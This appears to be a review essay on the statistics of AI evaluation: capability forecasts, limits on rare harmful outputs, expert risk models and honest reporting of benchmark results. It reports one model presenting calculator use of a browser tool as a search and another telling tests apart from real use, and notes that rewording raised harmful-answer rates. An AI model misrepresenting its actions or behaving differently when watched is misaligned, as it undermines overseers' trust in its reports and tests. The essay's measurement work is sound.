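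Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the amount of test code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. If the new method used 10% fewer tokens for the same code, loss per token would rise by 11% for an equally good model. That can't explain a fall in loss in 2026, but it could have made earlier progress look slower than it was. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against computing power, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

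Even a correct forecast of pretraining loss would not be enough to forecast capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, likewise recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss does not capture later improvements.

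### How well have forecasts done?

The most systematic backtest is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight trend shapes on four measures of capability. It fits each shape to the early data, predicts all the later data, then adds one more observation and repeats. Growth had sped up on METR's horizons, the capability index and a mathematics index. The best shape overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems called WeirdML.

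This test is much more relevant to forecasting than leaving out single results, and it provides strong evidence of an acceleration in programming and mathematics. It doesn't establish the growth rate, because several faster-than-linear shapes did nearly as well on each measure. Epoch AI concludes that the rate can't be determined.

The test also measures the size of the errors, not how often the intervals contained the outcome. The record is far too short to estimate that frequency, called coverage. The METR tests begin in January 2024, so there is time for only four separate six-month forecasts by April 2026. A method whose intervals contain the outcome 60% of the time would get all four right 13% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that coverage exceeds 90% would take 29 successes in a row, or more than 14 years of six-month forecasts. Using several capability measures adds little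 evidence because they tend to speed up together.

Individual forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress was much slower. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative.

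That forecast is hard to score properly because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains the whole forecast range. The interval is also too wide to distinguish between rival growth rates. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about 5 hours. Doubling every 7 months would have given 6.4 hours, and doubling every 3.5 months would have given 8.2 hours, both inside the interval. Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so newer systems don't make scoring easier.

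A longer forecast has yet to be tested. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on their original capability scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this line gives a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the extrapolation naive and warn that it ignores what drives the trend. If growth speeds up or slows before then, the interval is not guaranteed to contain the outcome 95% of the time.

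### What a forecast can state

A forecaster can give an honest range by stating which futures it covers. For example, suppose METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is right and the best time horizon doubles every 3.5 to 7 months. Two years after Opus 4.6, the best horizon would be between 57 and 7,650 hours, or from about a week and a half of work to nearly four years. After six months, it would be between 10 and 217 hours. Most of that range comes from not knowing the present horizon, so better tests would narrow it considerably. Over two years, the growth rate adds nearly as much uncertainty as the starting point, and better tests of current systems would not remove the uncertainty about growth.

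The best horizon achieved so far can't fall, so a lower limit for today's best system is also a lower limit for every later date. An upper limit for later dates requires an assumption about growth.

A forecaster can also weight the different shapes by probability, but the data barely constrain these weights, so readers need to see them. Readers also need to see the separate forecasts, because an average can hide them. In the 12-hour example, giving the two growth rates equal weight puts the midpoint on a logarithmic scale at 424 hours after two years, but neither rate leads to that value. If the forecaster declares the weights and the rule for recognizing a break before new results arrive, others can at least score the forecast fairly.

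For planning, it is often more useful to project when systems will reach a given level than how capable they will be on a given date. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) takes 3.8 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace and 27 at the slower one. These waiting times differ only twofold, while the horizons projected for two years from now differ 11-fold. Systems may never reach a one-month horizon if growth levels off, but a developer who needs safeguards in place by the time they do has to plan for the earliest plausible date.

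## How small can the chance of a rare harmful act be shown to be?

A developer who adds safeguards also has to show that harmful acts have become rare enough. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At that scale, a harmful act that occurs once in a million queries would happen thousands of times a day.

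The simplest evidence is a test in which no harmful act occurs. It gives an honest upper limit on the rate of such acts without assumptions about curves, factors or tails. Claiming a lower rate from the same test requires assumptions that can't be checked with that test.

### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose each trial has the same probability $p$ of ending in a harmful act, and the trials are independent. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

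$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\log 0.05=2.996$. If the true rate is above the limit, a clean record has less than a 5% chance. This holds for every true rate and every sample size, so the limit is honest in the strict sense. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, gives a limit of 13.9% after 20 clean trials. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, the limit falls below 1% after 299 clean trials and below 0.1% after 2,995.

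After 10,000 trials with no harmful acts, the upper limit on the rate of such acts is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 harmful acts, though the true number could be zero. An attacker who could try 1,000 times would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the limit down to one expected act per billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean trials.

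Kaur argues that clean results are still good evidence about common harms, and measures how well they distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, a clean result is 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence.

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. But using the campaign as evidence requires knowing how often it breaks safe and unsafe systems, which the $3/n$ limit doesn't require.

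### Independent trials under the conditions of use

Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts with 100 attempts at each. If the prompt alone determines whether the system does harm, there are only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. Prompts matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had an AI system reword harmful questions without trying to trick the system under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

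The trials also have to resemble real use, because the limit applies only to the kind of use the analyst sampled. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives limits on an AI agent's chance of completing a dangerous multi-step task, warns that such limits depend on assumptions about how results carry over to new conditions, and that audits don't test those assumptions. Even if the trials match real use perfectly, the limit doubles if the scorer misses half of the harmful acts.

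OpenAI has tried to match the conditions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older system, removed its last reply and had the new system write another. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these new replies to predict the rate after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This happened 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, compared with a predicted 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

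After release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of real use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. For a single kind of behaviour and a detector that never misses it, the $3/n$ rule would give a limit of about 4 in a million. Their threshold is 29 in a million, because they assume the search reliably finds only behaviours that occur at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million conversations, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion.

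A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, since it may be able to tell them apart. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

### Making rare acts more common in the test

A developer can sometimes estimate a very low rate without waiting for the act to happen by chance. Angell and colleagues alter a system's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If $q(x)$ is the altered system's probability of giving answer $x$ and $p(x)$ is the original's, the estimated rate for one query is

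$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered system gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, importance sampling, matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates of around 1 in 10,000.

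The estimate is correct on average but isn't an honest upper limit. If the altered system rarely produces some kind of harm that the original produces, most runs will miss that harm and give too low an estimate. The method also requires access to the system's internals.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour from the system's replies alone. They approach a rare event in stages, such as long answers, then the longest tenth of those, and so on. If each stage has a 10% probability given the one before, four stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This works for behaviour that comes in degrees, such as excessive length or repetition, but helps little with a harmful act that has no milder version. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they caution against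 reading the results as rates in real use.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Other methods extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that a system almost always refuses usually has a small elicitation probability. As the number of queries grows, so does the largest of these probabilities, and the method forecasts how fast:

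1. The analyst estimates the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ test queries.
2. They convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher: $\log S(\psi)=b-a\psi$.
4. They extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

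The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest values approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, which gives the straight line on this scale.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

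To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI system write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

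The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts these will be, because the method gives no error bars.

Most of the tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the chance of any harmful answer, because estimating the latter takes many samples. The forecasts were still accurate in a smaller test that sampled answers. Angell and colleagues can estimate these probabilities with less computation, and they also predicted the worst case among unseen queries well. But their larger set had only 2.3 times as many queries as the smaller one, and a random split must have put rewordings of the same questions in both.

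Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations to at most 1,000 times as many queries, and always drew the smaller and larger sets from the same source. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating to a million times as many. If one real query in a million uses a trick that always works, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no example of it.

### How quickly does the tail settle?

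The slope $a$ is a tail coefficient. A quantity has tail coefficient $\tau$ if its chance of exceeding a large value $x$ is about $Cx^{-\tau}$. For $a$, the quantity is $1/(-\log p)$. The coefficient matters just as much for the size of a harm. Suppose 1% of security incidents cost more than $1 million. If $\tau=1$, one in 10,000 costs more than $100 million, but if $\tau=2$, only one in a million does.

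Most distributions follow this formula only far out in the tail, so the analyst has to choose a threshold and ignore everything below it. A standard method, Hill's estimator, uses the $k$ values above the threshold and has a standard error of about $\tau/\sqrt k$. Lowering the threshold reduces this error but adds bias, because it includes values too far from the extreme tail for the formula to hold. The analyst faces the same trade-off when choosing a window on a success curve.

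Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, measure how quickly the tail settles with a second number, $\beta$. If $F(x)$ is the probability of a value no larger than $x$, they assume

$$\left|1-F(x)-Cx^{-\tau}\right|\ \le\ C'x^{-\tau(1+\beta)}$$

so a larger $\beta$ means that the tail settles sooner. If the analyst knows $\beta$, the best threshold keeps about $n^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ of the largest values, and both the error and the interval shrink like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$. For 1,000 observations, and ignoring constants, this gives:

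| $\beta$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Exact power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values above the threshold | 10 | 32 | 100 | 251 | 1,000 |
| Size of the error | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

This is the same rate as for a curve with $\beta$ derivatives, and an unknown $\beta$ causes the same difficulty as unknown smoothness. Carpentier and Kim prove that no interval can be honest for every tail in the slower class and also shrink at the faster rate when the tail approaches a power law faster. An analyst who can't rule out $\beta=0.5$ therefore needs an interval with a width on the order of 0.18, even if the tail is an exact power law, for which 0.03 would have been enough.

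To get the shorter interval, the analyst must exclude slow-settling tails that lie close to fast-settling ones. If $\beta_1$ is the lowest value the analyst considers possible, the excluded margin must be at least of order $n^{-\beta_1/(2\beta_1+1)}$. This is as large as the estimation error, so there is no twofold range over which the analyst can avoid exclusions, as there is for a whole success curve. The analyst must also supply $C'$, and Carpentier and Kim acknowledge that there is no simple way to choose it.

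Jones and colleagues always fit the line to ten values. For a test of 1,000 queries, ten is a suitable number if the tail has a $\beta$ of about 0.25, which means it settles very slowly. Using so few values keeps bias low, but even an efficient estimate from ten values has a standard error of about a third of the coefficient. In the worked example, changing the slope by one standard error changes the forecast from 1.7% to 0.7% or 6%, depending on the direction. Both figures also depend on the ten values lying where the tail has settled.

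### Combining clean tests with prior evidence

Engineers who certify self-driving cars have the same problem. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles to establish a very low accident rate. They use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with what engineers already know about the design.

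*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the general approach. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, instead of a complete prior distribution, and then reports the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Suppose an assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the harm rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger number $b$. In the worst case, the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and otherwise just above $b$, where a bad system is hardest to detect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) derives two-point priors of this kind for self-driving cars. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence in the claim is

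$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 100,000 and $b$ at 1 in 10,000, the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on $\theta$:

| Prior confidence $\theta$ | 50% | 80% | 90% | 94% | No prior, $3/n$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trials needed | 32,700 | 17,300 | 8,300 | 2,100 | 30,000 |

A 90% prior saves almost three quarters of the trials, and a 95% prior would let the assessor make the claim without any test. The 95% attached to the claim is a degree of belief, not coverage. If the true rate is just above 1 in 10,000, a system still has a 44% chance of getting through 8,300 trials without a harmful act, whereas the $3/n$ rule keeps that chance at 5%.

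More testing can't always make up for weak prior evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers using a self-driving car's record in old conditions as evidence about new ones, much as a developer might want to count an older system's clean record towards a new one. With 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, adding 1,000 from the old ones raises confidence from 84% to only about 90%. As more old scenarios are added, confidence levels off at a value that depends on the prior beliefs.

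If the trials may be correlated, more trials without a failure can reduce confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this happens under some weak prior beliefs. A slightly too unreliable system would also produce a long run of successes if each result tended to repeat the last. Salako and Muhammad likewise report that small departures from independence can change conservative answers substantially. They add that the most conservative prior for one claim may not be the most conservative for another.

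Another approach starts from some confidence that the software has no faults at all. If that confidence is 90% and a test produces no failures, the least favourable prior gives a 97% chance of no failure in as many further uses as the test contained. The chance is 93% for ten times as many uses, and it never falls below 90% for any number of uses. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could justify certifying an aircraft in stages. Flight tests would support flying a small fleet for six months, and the record from those months would then support flying a larger fleet for the next six.

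A developer could release an AI system gradually in the same way, but the belief that a language model will never do something harmful is hard to defend. Angell and colleagues asked five safety-trained systems 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Depending on the system, between 18% and 99.5% of the questions produced a harmful answer at least once.

### Multiplying expert judgments

For harms that depend on what people do with an AI system, there may be no relevant trials at all. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each estimates the expected yearly damage as

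$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}$$

Murray and colleagues first estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. For one of the nine models, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Murray and colleagues also had AI systems give estimates in the role of experts, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. A computer simulation then draws values for every factor from each expert's stated range, multiplies them and pools the results.

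In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

Multiplication can make errors much larger. If each of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 9. If the experts overestimate all four by a factor of 3, the product is too high by a factor of 81. Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards also assumes that they fail independently. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both fail together 2% of the time under that assumption. Without it, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and *R-BED*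 recommends using this whole range unless there is evidence of independence.

The spread of the pooled results shows how uncertain the experts feel and how much they disagree. It has no coverage guarantee, because the experts' ranges can be narrow even when their errors are large. Nine experts who have read the same incident reports may agree closely and all be wrong. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the human experts, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate.

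To check the experts' 90% ranges, someone would have to record the number of attackers, their attempts, their successes and the damage after AI systems reach the stated benchmark scores, then count how often the ranges contained the outcome. As with capability forecasts, showing that coverage exceeds 90% would take 29 independent ranges, all of them correct. Nine models with four factors each provide 36 ranges, but these are far from independent, and many failed attacks never become known.

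The increase due to AI is even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. A randomized trial could measure part of it by giving AI help to only some teams of testers and comparing how often each group breaks into a practice network. This would measure AI's effect on the chance of success, but not on how many people decide to attack. Even a complete record would provide little information about the risk of the rarest and most damaging attacks. If each year is an independent trial with the same risk, 20 years without such an attack would still allow a yearly probability of 14%.

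## How should an evaluation be designed and reported?

### What evaluators report now

Most published evaluations have no error bars. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found only point estimates in 21 of 28 sets of results on AI hiring tools. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) found that 39% of 46 surgical AI studies reported no measure of uncertainty, and just one reported confidence intervals.

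*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it. None of the developers specified what result would have overturned their conclusions.

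Error bars became more common in 2026, but many are too short for the way people read them. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that developers who plot error bars usually either show one standard error on each side, which gives about 68% coverage, or don't label the bars. METR's chart was the only one Arawjo found with 95% intervals. The software company Vellum relays standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Anthropic's results on a science benchmark, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7%. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by more than three standard errors of the difference, but Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by less than one.

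Some guidance allows error bars to show either standard errors or confidence intervals. A NIST draft recommends reporting one or the other, according to ExecutiveGov. The author checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepts bars of one standard error if the paper says that is what they show; *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reproduces the checklist's wording. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed standard for software engineering, requires a confidence interval and its level for every main result.

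Even careful intervals usually cover only one source of error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) resamples whole papers, because a reviewing system that catches one planted error in a paper is more likely to catch the others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives intervals that account for the choice of prompts and lists what they omit, including errors by the AI judge and differences between training runs. METR's intervals account for the choice of tasks. None of these intervals accounts for the choice of statistical model.

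### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on the same 228 tasks and reports the best score. If every prompt has a true success rate of 50% and the scores are independent, the best score will be 5.1 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval will contain the true rate only 78% of the time. Real prompts tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the bias smaller, but it can still be large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured a bias of up to 8.8 points after a search over 100 prompts with 100 test items. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items.

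The same selection happens on leaderboards. In simulations based on a public leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the top-ranked system was actually the best 0% to 58% of the time. The proposed remedy is to report the set of systems that the data can't rule out as the best, using a cut-off that accounts for all the comparisons together. At 95% confidence, these sets contained 8 to 35 systems.

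Comparing systems on the same items helps because item difficulty partly cancels out. In *PaperCritic* (2026), the separate intervals for the new system and Claude Opus 5 overlap, but the paired interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 11.8 points. However, this is one of five comparisons, and the intervals aren't adjusted for that. A standard correction would widen the paired interval to about −1.5 to 13.6 points, and the lead would no longer be clear.

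The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets a developer consult the same reserved items many times. A program keeps these items hidden and, for each new prompt, compares the score on the developer's own items with the score on the hidden ones. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the score on the developer's items; otherwise it returns the hidden score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. The developer learns so little about the hidden items that tuning prompts to them becomes difficult.

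The number of hidden items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and roughly with the square root of the number of disagreements the budget allows. Still, a standard bound requires about 1,660 items to measure 100 prompts to within 5 points with 95% confidence, even if the developer fixes all the prompts in advance. The reusable holdout requires more, so it suits large question sets better than small suites such as METR's 228 tasks.

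### Separating the search from the report

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a protocol called SIREN for reporting results after a search:

1. The developer finishes the search and freezes a shortlist of prompts or other settings.
2. They take a fresh pool of items and split it in two at random. The scores on the first part give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
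3. They compute the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second part.
4. They repeat the split, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.
5. A bootstrap gives the interval. It counts each item's effect on the weights as well as on the final scores.

The tests of SIREN covered mathematics and law questions, 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. The winner's score on the reused pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In the worst group of 44 cases, the winner's score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 15 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

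This comparison makes SIREN look better than it is, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture. The weights in these experiments are nearly equal (candidates that score 40% and 30% get about 52% and 48%), so the mixture performs much like the plain average of the shortlist. A developer who deploys only the winner will usually do better than the mixture. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about the default in 165 of 176 cases.

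SIREN's gradual weights make its intervals more reliable. In a simulation with two candidates of similar quality, picking a single winner in each split reduced coverage to 89.8%, because the bootstrap didn't capture the variation from switching between winners. With gradual weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. The guarantee applies to a fixed shortlist and doesn't cover how the result would change if the developer repeated the search. A developer who will deploy one winner can choose it on some items and report its score on others.

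### Correcting an automated grader

AI graders make it easy to score thousands of answers, but their errors don't average out. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators can also use that sample to correct the estimate.

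Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, describe the method, called prediction-powered inference. Let $g$ be the grader's verdict and $y$ the human one. With $n$ answers that both have graded and $N$ that only the grader has, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i^{\text{new}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\lambda g_i\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$, if the grader passes 58% of the large set and 57% of the small set, and humans pass 50% of the small set, the estimate is $58-7=51\%$. If the human-graded answers are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is. A bad grader only makes the estimate noisier, and a smaller $\lambda$ limits the added noise.

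Suppose people grade 228 answers to independent tasks, the grader scores 10,000 more, and about half of all answers are correct. The 95% margins, in points, are:

| Agreement between grader and humans | Human grades only | $\lambda=1$ | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±6.5 | ±4.2 | ±4.0 |
| 70% | ±6.5 | ±7.2 | ±6.0 |

In an image-recognition test, Boyeau and colleagues used the models' own confidence as the grader and gained as much precision as about 50% more human labels would have given. The method reduces the need for human grades, but not for more tasks.

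The intervals from this method are accurate only in large samples. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents R-AutoEval+, which has a guarantee that holds at any sample size. Park and colleagues give the example of finding the most compressed version of a language model that loses at most 10% of its performance.

For each version, the evaluator in effect bets against the claim that the version loses more than that. They start with one unit and bet on each new batch of human grades, accepting the version if their money reaches 20 units. Before each bet, they choose how much to rely on the automated grader by checking which level of reliance would have earned the most on earlier batches. If the version does lose too much, no bet is favourable at any level of reliance, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is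 at most 5%. Tuning the reliance doesn't invalidate the test, because it uses only earlier batches. If the grader turns out to be poor, the reliance falls towards zero and the method becomes an ordinary test with human grades.

### A protocol for two-hour tasks

In the running example, a developer could combine these precautions when deciding whether a system's success rate on two-hour tasks is below a safety threshold.

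The first step is to write down the estimand, the threshold and the candidate assumptions before seeing any results. The estimand should be an average over a stated population of tasks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026) that tests alone generally can't certify that a system is right on every task in a large structured family, because all its failures may be on untested tasks. An evaluation can estimate a separate average for each kind of work, but if the kinds have nothing in common, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

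Next, the developer randomly divides the task families into two parts. They use one part to choose prompts and tools and to fix bugs, and the other only for the reported result. As with any sample split, the interval is then valid for the chosen settings, but it is computed from fewer families. A developer who can tune the system on unrelated tasks can use all the families for the reported result.

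The analyst then computes an interval $C_k$ under each candidate assumption $k$ and reports their union, meaning the range from the lowest limit to the highest, as suggested earlier for time horizons. If assumption $k^*$ is right,

$$P\Big(\theta\in\bigcup_k C_k\Big)\ \ge\ P\left(\theta\in C_{k^*}\right)\ \ge\ 95\%$$

The analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of candidate assumptions but must keep all of them, including those that give inconvenient answers. Taking the union of their intervals is useful only when no single assumption allows every curve the others allow. If one does, its interval is enough, and adding the others can only make the result longer.

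We use two assumptions from earlier. One is a curvature limit of 2, which gives the bias-aware interval of ±12 points. The other is that success never rises with task length. Neither implies the other, because the curvature limit allows success to rise gently, while the assumption that success never rises still allows a sudden drop.

### Checking the coverage of the whole procedure

An analyst who finds the union too long might use the data to choose an interval instead. For example, they could use the shorter curvature interval unless the average over its window differs significantly from the average within one doubling of two hours, in which case they would switch to the interval for curves that never rise.

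To check such a rule, the analyst can simulate many sets of results from a known curve, run the complete procedure on each set, including the choice of model complexity, and count how often the interval contains the true value. The simulated results should include the correlation within task families. With 2,000 repetitions, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

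For rules this simple, we can calculate the coverage with normal approximations instead. We again treat the 228 tasks as independent and evenly spread, and use four possible truths, the first three from earlier examples:

- **Steady fall:** success falls by 10 points per doubling and is 50% at two hours.
- **Early fall:** success drops faster before two hours, then stays at 31% until about 7.6 hours.
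- **Sudden drop:** success is 70% up to two hours and 20% beyond.
- **Rise:** success increases by 10 points per doubling around two hours.

| Reported interval | Length for a steady fall | Steady fall | Early fall | Sudden drop | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature at most 2 | 24 points | 97% | 45% | 1% | 97% |
| Never rises | 57 points | over 99% | 98% | 98% | 70% |
| Choice made on the same tasks | 26 points | 97% | 54% | 6% | 95% |
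| Choice made on half the tasks | 34 points | 97% | 67% | 15% | 96% |
| Union of both | 57 points | over 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Using the data to choose the window width appears to work if the analyst tests it only on a steady fall. With the early fall, the check detects a problem only 18% of the time. It can't detect the sudden drop, because the wide and narrow windows both average 45%. Choosing the width on half the tasks and computing the interval from the other half improves coverage, mainly because the interval is longer.

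The union has good coverage for all four curves, but it is 28 points long for the rise and 88 for the sudden drop. It also fails if both assumptions are wrong. For example, if success fell steadily except for a narrow dip to 10% at two hours that ended within half a doubling on each side, the union would cover the truth only about 25% of the time. A simulation can expose a weakness like this, but good results on a few curves don't prove that the procedure is honest for the rest.

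### Several curvature limits, and the cost of splitting

The report should also show how the answer changes with the curvature limit $M$. The next table gives the margin of the curvature interval, in points, before taking the union. The first row is the earlier result for independent tasks. The second assumes that the system passes or fails each of the 79 task families as a whole. The third assumes that the developer also reserved half the families for tuning.

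| $M$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 228 independent tasks | ±11 | ±12 | ±14 | ±16 | ±18 |
| 79 whole families | ±18 | ±19 | ±21 | ±24 | ±28 |
| Half of those families | ±25 | ±25 | ±28 | ±32 | ±37 |

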